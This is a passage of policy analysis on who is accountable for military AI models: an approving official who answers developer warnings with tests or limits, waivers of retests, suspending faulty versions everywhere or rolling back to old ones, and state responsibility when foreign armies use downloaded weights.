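One named official should therefore approve the combination of version, tools and tasks. That official would have to respond to each of the developer's warnings with a test or a restriction, such as a limit of 200 sites on each list. In the example, the official would be at fault for doing neither. If the developer had concealed the weakness, the developer would be mostly at fault. If the official had set the limit and the commander had ignored it, the commander would be accountable for what happened to the depot.

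The Pentagon board that can waive non-statutory requirements might waive a retest. If it did, its members should sign for the risk, because the official who wanted the test could not fairly be held responsible for its absence.

Someone also needs the power to withdraw a version after an accident. The ICRC recommends suspending a system with serious faults and using it again only after modification, retesting and a new review. If only the brigade commander could suspend the model, other brigades would continue to use it. The official who approved the version could suspend it everywhere, but an abrupt suspension during a battle could endanger soldiers who depend on it. The old version would be the safest replacement, if the headquarters had kept it.

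When a foreign army downloads a model's weights, no supplier has a contractual or other duty to warn it about faults, so its own testers must find them. Its government would still be responsible under international law for what its forces did with the model.
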